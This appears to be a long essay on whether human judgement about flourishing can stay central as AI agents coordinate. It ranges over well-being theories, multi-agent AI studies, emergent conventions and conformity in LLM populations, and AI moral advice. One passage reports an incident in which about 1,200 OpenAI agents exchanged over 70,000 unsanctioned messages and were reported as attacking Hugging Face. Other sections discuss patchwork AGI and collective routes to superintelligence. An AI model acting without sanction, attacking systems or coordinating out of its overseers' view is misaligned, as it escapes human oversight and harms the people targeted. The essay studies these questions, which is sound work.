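# Can human judgement about flourishing stay central when AI agents coordinate better than people?

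## What is flourishing, and what would it mean for human judgement to stay central?

Flourishing is a person's life going well as a whole. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists of, but they assumed that people would judge it, whether that meant the person living the life or their family, neighbours, church or government. AI agents put that assumption in doubt. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or other systems, so it can book, buy, schedule and negotiate as well as answer questions. As companies and public bodies hand more of this work to agents, agents increasingly shape how people live, and it becomes less clear whether people can still decide what counts as living well.

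Suppose a town has one AI agent match tenants to flats, another draw up the hospital rota, and a third send carers to older residents. The agents bargain with each other to fit these plans together. A nurse moves to a flat nearer the ward, her shift starts an hour later, and the carer who used to visit her father at nine now comes at seven. Waiting lists shrink. No committee of residents could have found this arrangement, and few residents could follow the reasons for it. Is life in the town now good, and who decides whether it is?

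Part of the difficulty is that the agents do not all work for the people whose lives they rearrange. A principal is the person or body an agent acts for, and the rota agent's principal is the hospital, although the evenings at stake belong to the nurses. The agents are very good at coordination, which means fitting the actions of many parties together by plan, negotiation, market or shared convention. The residents coordinated less well before, through letting agencies and shift swaps on a noticeboard. But whether an extra hour at home is worth leaving a street where the nurse knows everybody is a judgement about ends, meaning what is worth having or doing for its own sake, and skill at coordination does not obviously bring skill at making such judgements.

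### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually call flourishing "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories, a classification that has become standard.

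One resident of the town, a widower in his seventies, shows where they disagree. The agents have found him a warm flat, good food, films he likes and a chess program pitched at his level. He is content. He has no friends and, when asked, says he wants none. Aristotle thought no such man existed. He wrote in Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that no one would choose to live without friends, even with every other good thing. Is the widower's life missing anything?

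For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so if the widower's days are as pleasant as they would be with friends, he lacks nothing. His own judgement is evidence of how pleasant they are. He is well placed to report how this afternoon felt, but less well placed to predict how he would feel after a year in a chess club. If an instrument could measure his pleasure more accurately than he reports it, a simple hedonist would have no reason to prefer his report. J.S. Mill gave human judgement a larger role. He thought some pleasures were higher in quality than others, and that the higher ones were those chosen by "competent judges", people who have known both kinds. Their choice is still evidence, but a machine that had experienced neither kind could not provide it and could only count the verdicts of people who had experienced both.

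Parfit argued that slaking a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no feeling in common, and are all pleasures because people want them while they are having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria. On the view Parfit calls preference-hedonism, the clear-headed state was better for Freud because he preferred it, and there is no separate quantity of pleasure for an instrument to measure. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, points out that if pleasure is simply a feeling, then hedonism, like an objective list, may count something as good for people who are indifferent to it, whereas if pleasure is or involves an attitude of liking or wanting, the person's own attitude is part of what makes the experience good.

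Robert Nozick's experience machine is the famous objection to hedonism. Someone plugs in for life and falsely believes that she is writing a great novel. If the agents gave the widower simulated friends whom he took for real ones, a hedonist would have to count it as a gain, but many people would call it a fraud. Hedonists reasonably reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue friendship and novels for their own sake, so hedonism can explain why we value real ones and recoil from the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at this one case.

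Desire theorists say that well-being is getting what one wants, and that the novelist on the machine does not get what she wants, which is to write a novel. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces how economists came to this view. A.C. Pigou thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he used people's desires, expressed in money, as an indirect measure of it. Later economists took well-being to be preference satisfaction itself, and John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

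However, fulfilling more of a person's desires doesn't always make their life better. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it soon hurts, and you have a lifetime's supply. You fulfil a strong desire every morning, yet hardly anybody would think their life had improved this way. An AI agent that scored itself on fulfilled desires could do very well by creating cravings it could easily satisfy. Parfit thought it more plausible to count only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. These are much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a judgement about how they want to live.

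Global desires can rest on ignorance too. In a standard example, an orphan trained as a monk from the earliest age turns down the chance to become a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to *informed* desires, the ones a person would have if they vividly grasped all the facts, leaving out any supposed facts about value. Perhaps the widower is like the monk, and would want friends if he knew what an evening with the people downstairs was like. If he still wouldn't want them, then on this theory he is missing nothing. Heathwood defends that result. He thinks it is at least as plausible that friendship would not benefit a person with truly no interest in it as that it would.

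But the appeal to informed desires gives the person less authority over what is good for him. What the widower says he wants becomes only a clue to what he would want if he were informed, and another person or a machine might estimate that better than he can. Desire theorists have tried to limit this problem. The Stanford entry holds that a benefit requires a desire the person actually has, since otherwise the theory is really an objective-list theory with an unusual way of finding out what is on the list. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, observed that giving him caviar would be no favour, even if he would love it after training his palate. Another repair is to ask what a fully informed version of the widower would want for the widower as he is. But the informed self might despise the ignorant one and wish him ill, and requiring it to aim only at his good makes the definition circular.

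Wanting something is also different from judging that it is good. A desire theorist counts the widower's wants as part of his good, but his opinions about what makes life good could be quite mistaken, and they count only as evidence.

On objective list theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. The widower is missing something even if he says he isn't. In the plain version of the theory, his verdict on his own life is neither part of what makes it good nor very strong evidence about it. Human judgement is still needed to decide what goes on the list. The Stanford entry says this takes reflective judgement, and that the rival theories depend on it too. The list may also include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, and then the widower's judging becomes one of the goods.

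Heathwood's story of Henry shows the trouble with the plain version. Henry reads that knowledge is a basic good and dutifully masters an entomology textbook. It does nothing for him and never will, so it is unclear whether he benefited. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, called it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage them at all. Thomas Nagel's example points the other way. An intelligent man suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. We pity him, and it hardly reassures us that he doesn't mind. The comparison between this custodian and a town of very attentive agents is uncomfortable.

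Hybrid theories are meant to accommodate both reactions. Parfit sketched one at the end of his essay, on which knowledge, love and rational activity are good for a person who also strongly wants them, but the goods and the desire each have little or no value without the other. A more demanding hybrid would require endorsement, meaning that the person accepts on reflection that something makes their life better. On a hybrid theory, the widower lacks an important good, and nobody can supply it by sending him companions he does not care for, because he would have to come to want them.

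Perfectionism is an objective list theory with an explanation of why things are good for people, namely that they perfect human nature. It descends from Aristotle's account of *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness. In *Book 9* Aristotle called man a political creature whose nature is to live with others, so the widower lacks something that belongs to a human life as such. Judgement has an unusually large role in this theory because Aristotle took the human good to lie in exercising reason well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* explains, that includes practical wisdom, which nobody can get from general rules alone. People acquire it through upbringing and practice, by learning to see on each occasion which course has the best reasons behind it. A nurse who let the agents settle every such question might get the right flat and the right shift and still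 lose part of what Aristotle thought a good life consists in. The argument has a known weakness, since one can admire a wise judge as a fine specimen of humanity and still doubt that being one makes her better off.

Philosophers disagree about which of these theories is right. Heathwood notes that we often don't need to choose one, since some acts harm or benefit people on every theory. Agents can therefore repair the heating and relieve pain without settling the debate. Researchers who measure flourishing take a similar approach. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) assesses it across happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The widower would presumably score well on happiness and badly on relationships, but those scores would not be enough to decide whether to leave him alone.

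### Three senses of "central"

Keeping human judgement central could mean that people supply the evidence. The agents ask residents how things are going, watch what they choose, and plan accordingly. This is compatible with any of the theories above, but it is the least secure role for people, because it lasts only while residents can tell the agents something the agents couldn't learn as well another way.

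It could instead mean that people have the last word. This requires authority, the standing to decide something, which a person can have without being the most likely to be right about it. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly believes would help her. No theory of well-being settles who has authority. The Stanford entry on well-being notes that an objective list theorist can consistently hold that people are often wrong about their own good and that nobody may interfere with them, and on some readings Mill came close to this view. A desire theorist, who thinks that people's good consists in getting what they want, could just as consistently let an agent decide everything, provided it tracked those wants better than people do. The case for giving people the last word therefore has to come from moral and political argument.

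Human judgement could also be central because judging is itself part of flourishing, as it is for Aristotle and for anyone who counts autonomy as part of a good life. In that case a better judge cannot judge for us without loss, for much the same reason that a better dancer cannot do our dancing. Endorsement is a weaker requirement. The nurse could meet it by looking over a rota she could never have drawn up and accepting, on reflection, that her life is better for it.

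A town can have any of these without the others. If agents read surveys and sensors and act as they see fit, residents supply evidence but decide nothing. If a council can veto plans that its members cannot understand, it has the final say but does little judging. The widower might think carefully about how he wants to live, and the housing agent might still move him across town.

### One life and a shared life

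So far we have mostly discussed one person's judgement about their own life. The town also has to make shared decisions, such as whether to run the hospital through the night or whether to build new flats on the old market. VanderWeele and Teubner's definition of flourishing covers the communities and surroundings a person lives in as well as the person. Most theories of well-being are less helpful here because they are about what is good for an individual, and philosophers still dispute whether a group can have well-being at all.

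Parfit's treatment of desire shows the gap between a person's well-being and her judgements about ends. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal illness and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never finds out. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so he turns to a version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life. That version may be right about well-being. But a resident who wants the market to stay open, though she never shops there, has also made a judgement about ends, and a measure of her well-being based on this theory would leave it out. Agents could in principle raise every resident's well-being by that measure while ignoring what any of them thought the town should be like.

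Individual judgements also don't combine automatically into a shared decision. Some residents of the care home want to stay up late, and the carers want to be home by nine. Each group is a good judge of its own evening, but neither has any special standing to decide the other's. A community needs a procedure for settling such conflicts, whether a vote, a negotiation or a council.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support flourishing, and that individual users and communities must keep the capacity to decide which goals a system pursues. They distinguish consented guidance, where people authorise a system to align their actions with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else defines or enforces those goals. The distinction is fairly clear for one person with one assistant. It is less clear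 in the town, because a majority may authorise a rota that also binds the nurses who voted against it, and those nurses are then held to a goal that other people chose.

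## How far does AI coordination already exceed what people can follow?

The agents in the imaginary town found a plan that no committee of residents could have found. So far, whether groups of real agents can do that depends heavily on the task. In some experiments a group does far better than one agent, but in many it does no better or a good deal worse. How well a group performs also doesn't tell us whether people could follow what it did, since a clumsy group can be as hard to follow as a skilful one.

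### How a group can do what no member can

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four agents could write a financial report that none of them could write alone. One agent directs the work. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code on those figures to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Such agents differ partly in their scaffolding, the software that gives an AI model tools and sets the order of its steps. Scaffolding that makes an agent better at one kind of work may make it worse at others, so agents come to have complementary skills.

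Groups also gain from parallel work, because a hundred copies of one agent can read a hundred filings at once. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that this often explains today's gains better than specialisation does. They say specialisation among agents is often superficial, because developers give one general model different prompts. The housing agent and the rota agent in the town could well be the same model with different instructions.

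Agents can divide work only if they can pass it to each other cheaply. Shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent give them standard ways to find tools, reach other agents and hand over tasks. Genewein and colleagues combine hardware improvements of about 1.5 times a year with efficiency improvements of about 3 times a year, and conclude that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This assumes the trends hold for a decade, and more advanced models might need much more computing.

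*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on the history and philosophy of science to argue that groups should think better than individuals. For decades most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on excess stomach acid, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, and they were right. A diverse group searches more widely and is slower to settle on a wrong answer, and some of its members can speculate while others stay cautious. But a hundred copies of one model lack this diversity, and Singer and Garzino Demo accept that current multi-agent systems fall short of what they have in mind.

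### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general.

Their argument starts from the patchy skills of AI models. The same model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Different agents have different gaps because their tools and scaffolding differ. This variety persists because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for a particular job. Once shared protocols let these agents find each other, an agent that lacks a skill can delegate to one that has it. The network can then do whatever any member can do, as well as jobs like the financial report that need several skills together.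 If the network comes to cover everything people routinely do, it is an AGI even though no single agent in it is.

How soon this happens depends on how easily firms can put agents to work. Firms that adopted electricity spent heavily on reorganising before they saw much benefit, and the same may happen with agents. The network of agents will stay sparse if deploying them stays costly, but it could become complex very quickly if the cost falls to almost nothing. General capability might build up slowly, or it might arrive suddenly with a better orchestrator, an agent or program that shares out tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think general capability could even emerge without an orchestrator.

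A laboratory can test a single AI system before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date before which it could be tested. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that persistently exchange a lot of information. The network might also include people, whom the agents could hire for narrow or physical jobs while setting the objectives themselves. The carer who now comes at seven because the agents' plan requires it is perhaps already in that position.

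I most doubt the step from a collection of skills to a general intelligence, because it assumes that the handoffs work. Tomašev and colleagues apply the hypothesis to a future network, not to today's agents.

### Collective routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask how agents that are already generally intelligent could become superintelligent, which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. One of the four routes they consider is collectives of agents. A fully automated corporation might act as a single agent, with aims distinct from those of its members. Alternatively, agents might trade in an economy where prices and auctions coordinate decisions that nobody planned as a whole.

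Central control might also work better for AI systems than for people. A human chief executive cannot talk to every employee, so firms have layers of managers who pass summaries upward. An AI chief executive could talk to everyone, and its employees could be copies of itself. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of identical models gains beyond doing many things at once.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) present the boldest version of the collective view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think intelligence has always been social and that its next great increase will be too. Language, writing and bureaucracy each gave people a new way to combine their minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than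 he was". People have lived for thousands of years with institutions they did not fully understand, but the grain accounts grew no faster than scribes could write, and another scribe could check them.

Evans and colleagues also point to their research on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They found that this working resembles a conversation in which distinct points of view are questioned and checked against each other, and they call it a "society of thought". When they amplified the conversation, the models solved hard problems more accurately. This supports the idea that good reasoning is social, but it raises doubt about whether progress needs many agents. If one model can produce the debate by itself, other agents may have little to add.

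### When a group does no better than one agent

Many studies have compared groups of agents with lone agents, but often unfairly, because the group uses more computing. Five agents that debate for two rounds make about ten calls to a model, while a lone agent may make only one. With the same computing, the lone agent could answer several times and choose its most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies for this problem. The group beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the lone agent could answer repeatedly and vote. Overall, groups scored an average of about 3 percentage points below a single answer and about 4 points below the stronger baselines.

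Debate between agents is usually compared with a single answer, which can be misleading. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote on the five agents' opening answers, before they read each other's, was more accurate than the debate, at 74.7%.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can lose information about its source but cannot add any. An agent that reads another agent's summary therefore has no more information than one that read the original. They found that single agents matched or beat groups with the same reasoning budget on questions that require combining several facts. Their argument assumes that the single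 agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which becomes less plausible as it reads more.

It also matters whether the agents start with the same information. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared what all the agents see, and X_1 to X_K what each of K agents sees privately. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that communication can add information about the answer only if

I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) > 0,

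which means that the private evidence, taken together, bears on the answer in a way that the shared evidence does not. The town's agents would meet this condition, because the hospital's agent knows the wards and the housing agent knows the flats. But they would still have to tell each other the right things. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among debating agents, they did worse than somebody guessing among the four options.

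Whether a group of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with matched computing. Compared with a single agent, groups ranged from 80.8% better on financial reasoning, which splits into separate parts, to 70.0% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work.

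In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents with separate roles scored 0.015 higher than one agent, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.80). With two to three times the computing, the team only matched the single agent.

AI agents can fail to coordinate in ordinary ways. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same piece of software. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that did both jobs. The agents sent vague or late messages, didn't do what they had said they would, and misjudged what their partners were doing. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

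Groups of agents have also had striking successes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps, while no single agent came close. So a group can be worth having when the work divides cleanly or when no one agent can see all the evidence. The town's plan divides only partly, because repairs to different flats are separate jobs but the nurse's shift and her father's carer depend on each other. None of these studies settles whether agents coordinate better than *people*. They mostly compare several agents with one, and a group that loses to a single agent might still beat a committee of residents.

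### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can influence each other even when they are poor at working together. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. They repeatedly paired copies of a language model at random from a population of 24. Each copy picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each could see its last five encounters, but the instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

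The populations also preferred some letters to others, even when single agents did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, new agents chose each about equally often, yet their populations favoured one of the two. Testing a new agent on its own would not reveal this bias, because it came from how agents responded to experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, next chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

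In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to four models and eleven pairs of words, with 1,000 runs for each combination. To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. For instance, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In most cases, large enough groups reached the same result every time.

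Agreement also depends on which agents can meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same records to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and words, the same word prevailed in most runs on every network, but GPT agents settled on "she" when everyone could meet everyone and mostly on "he" when each had only four neighbours. A few stubborn agents could also overturn an established convention. On the most unequal network, this typically took 3% of the population if the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions and 16% if their positions were random.

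Letters and pronouns are trivial, but opinions behave in a similar way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two positions, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what the others thought and asked for its view. Its chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

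P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first, h is the model's own leaning, and β is the strength of its tendency to conform. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time, but if 95% of the others hold the second, it chooses the first only about 4% of the time. A group that starts out almost united behind the second opinion will therefore stay there, although the same agents would have moved towards the first from an even start.

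With Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group like this, and with ChatGPT about 30% could. De Marzo and colleagues call the result collective misalignment, but they measured a departure from the models' own leaning, which might itself be wrong by human standards.

The experiments show how a group of agents can reach an outcome that nobody chose and that testing its members one at a time would not have revealed. They don't show an emergent goal, which is a goal that a group pursues although no person or single agent set it, because a group can share a word or an opinion without pursuing anything.

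### Speed, volume and comprehension

People may fail to follow a group of agents because the agents act too quickly, produce too much to read, or produce output that people can't understand even after reading all of it.

AI is already faster than people at some kinds of work. Genewein and colleagues mention AI translating a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The naming games are weaker evidence of speed. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), populations that reached agreement did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the classic mathematical model of the game, but that comparison counts interactions rather than seconds and doesn't include people's speed.

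The clearest evidence that AI agents can exchange more than people can read comes from outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by an outside research institute, covers a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 unsanctioned messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If each item took 30 seconds to read, one person would need about 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours, and long files would take longer. Fifteen people could finish in a week, but each would have read only a fifteenth of the exchange, and they would then have to piece it together.

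There is much less evidence for a comprehension gap. None of the experiments above tested how well people understood what a group of agents was doing. Researchers who studied the groups closely often understood them well. Flint and colleagues' equations predicted what large populations would do, and Khatua and colleagues could explain why pairs of coding agents failed. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best way to organise the agents in 87% of new cases, although it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. These were fairly simple groups, often copies of one model choosing between two words, and a network that ran a town would be much harder to understand.

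A nurse might ask why AI agents moved her shift. If the agents only act too fast or exchange too many messages for people to follow, someone with enough time could trace the reason, and she could decide whether she accepts it. But if people can't understand how the agents coordinate, even a complete record of what they said to each other would not give her a reason she could judge.

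## Could AI know better than people what makes their lives go well?

If nobody can give the nurse a reason for her new shift that she is able to judge, she might still accept it on trust, as she would a doctor's prescription. That would make sense if the agents knew better than she did what was good for her. They might, because psychologists have found that people are often poor judges of what will make them happy.

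### How well people know their own good

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested such forecasts on academics waiting to hear whether they would get tenure, a permanent post that they usually have to leave the university without. The researchers asked assistant professors how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the years after either decision, and asked former assistant professors who had already had their decisions how happy they were. The assistant professors greatly overestimated how unhappy failure would make them, and also overestimated how happy success would make them. For the first five years, they predicted about 5.9 with tenure and 3.4 without it, while those who had been through it reported about 5.2 and 4.7.

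Gilbert and Wilson's explanation is that people are good at coming to terms with bad news but don't foresee that they will. The rejected professor decides the department was unfriendly anyway and finds other work she likes.

Another person's experience can be a better guide to what we will enjoy than our own imagination. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much one other woman had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's predictions were off by roughly half as much, although most of the women thought the profile would be more useful. An AI system could draw on the reports of a million people who had moved house or joined a club, and might well predict better than the widower how he would feel after a year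 of chess evenings.

The tenure study compared different people, so the academics still waiting for a decision may have differed from those already denied tenure. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the apparent error in these studies came from the questions. People asked how they will feel about an event tend to imagine themselves thinking about it, but researchers often compare their answers with how they later feel in general. They found that forecasts were considerably more accurate when the later question also asked about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also exaggerate their future feelings in studies without this mismatch.

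People can also exaggerate how an outcome will make them feel and still choose well. Someone choosing between two flats mainly needs to know which is better, and the professors were right that tenure would be better than no tenure. The studies also measured feelings, which may not be all that matters. A hedonist would count a mistake about future feelings as a mistake about what is good for us, but a professor who would be equally content elsewhere could still reasonably want to stay and finish her book.

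People know things about themselves that observers don't. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked all the ratings against laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends were better judges of how intelligent or creative they were. The widower also knows why he turned down the last invitation, and that he promised his wife he would keep up her garden. An agent would depend on him to tell it these things.

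### What people think of AI's moral advice

Most of the evidence on AI concerns advice about dilemmas, not forecasts of happiness. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

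Ordinary raters might miss flaws that an ethicist would notice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy among its raters. It used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have seen Appiah's answers in training. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one example of his writing so that the two sets of advice would be similar in style.

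Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found the two sources about equally useful, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). When they saw both side by side without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%, though the preference among experts and MBA students could easily be due to chance.

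People who had read such advice were more willing to take it. In a larger experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6% would rather hear from a human expert than an AI system before reading either's advice. Among people who read both, the figure was 53.2% when the sources were named and 46.3% when they were hidden.

These results show that people find AI's advice at least as good as a well-regarded expert's, which is some evidence that it is good. But the raters were not facing the dilemmas themselves, and they never learned what happened to anyone who took the advice. They may also have rated the advice highly because it was well written. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder reports could partly explain its ratings. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024)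 found that people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed this preference to style. Style is less likely to explain the findings of Meincke and colleagues, who tried to keep it constant.

AI advice can also read well but be unreliable. Maximilian Maier and colleagues found that models favoured inaction over action even more strongly than people do, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Unlike people, the models also favoured one of the answers "yes" and "no" over the other, so rewording a question could change the advice.

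It is also odd to use people's ratings to show that AI judges better than people, because their approval is weak evidence if they are bad judges of how to live, and they have less need of the AI if they are good ones. Still, many of us recognise good advice that we could never have come up with, so ratings can more easily support the claim that AI gives people good ideas than the claim that it should overrule them.

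### Testing the reasoning behind the advice

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluating the reasoning behind a model's advice. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. An agent that recommended the chess club to every widower would often be right, but it would give the same advice to a widower who hated clubs, because it would not be considering the particular man. Haas and colleagues therefore argue that competence is the better guide to how a model will behave in new cases. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's account of the paper gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant.

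*MoReBench* (2025) assesses AI models' reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. A criterion might be that the reasoning identifies an affected person, or that it explains how two considerations bear on each other. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another AI model then checks which criteria the tested model's reasoning meets, and meeting one with a negative weight lowers the score.

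The philosophers also tested whether the scoring favoured particular answers. For 30 dilemmas, one group wrote good arguments for one course of action and another group did the same for the alternative. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is a good result for a test of reasoning, but it also means that a model could score equally highly whether it argued that the widower needs friends or that he should be left alone.

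In *MoReBench*, larger models and those better at mathematics, coding and science did not reliably reason better about morality. Many models also favoured particular theories, especially Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce, and Kant's ethics of duty. If the town's agents did the same, their advice would reflect a controversial moral theory that the residents hadn't chosen. The test was also limited because, for many commercial models, it could examine only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit what produced the answer.

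A written dilemma also makes the model's task easier, because whoever wrote it has already picked out the facts that matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared models with laypeople and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the laypeople on standard dilemmas, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. The town's agents would have to pick out the important facts themselves. The housing agent's records might hold 400 facts about the widower, with nothing to mark his promise about the garden as the one that matters.

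### Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own reasons?

Suppose AI becomes a better judge than most people in some domain. Someone who defers to it lets its judgement settle what she believes, even when her own judgement differs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two accounts of how she should defer.

Linda Zagzebski holds that when an authority judges better than we do, its verdict should replace our own reasons. Philosophers call her view preemptionism, and the main argument for it rests on the authority's track record. If a radiology system reads scans more accurately than a doctor, she will do best, on average, by adopting its answer every time, because mixing in her own impressions will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

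On the total-evidence account, which Lange defends, the authority's verdict is a weighty reason that she adds to the reasons she already has. Suppose that an agent is right 90% of the time about whether a flat will suit someone, and that the nurse is right 70% of the time about herself. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent and that neither answer is likelier at the outset. If they disagree, the probability that the agent is right is

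(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

The nurse should follow the agent on either account, but she should be 90% confident that it is right if its verdict replaces her own reasons, and 79% confident if she counts them too. Suppose she knows something about this flat that makes her right 95% of the time. The probability that the agent is right then falls to about 32%, and she should trust herself on the total-evidence account. A defender of replacement could answer that the agent has no authority to replace her reasons in this case, because it is no longer the better judge. That seems right, but she can find that out only by looking at her own reasons first.

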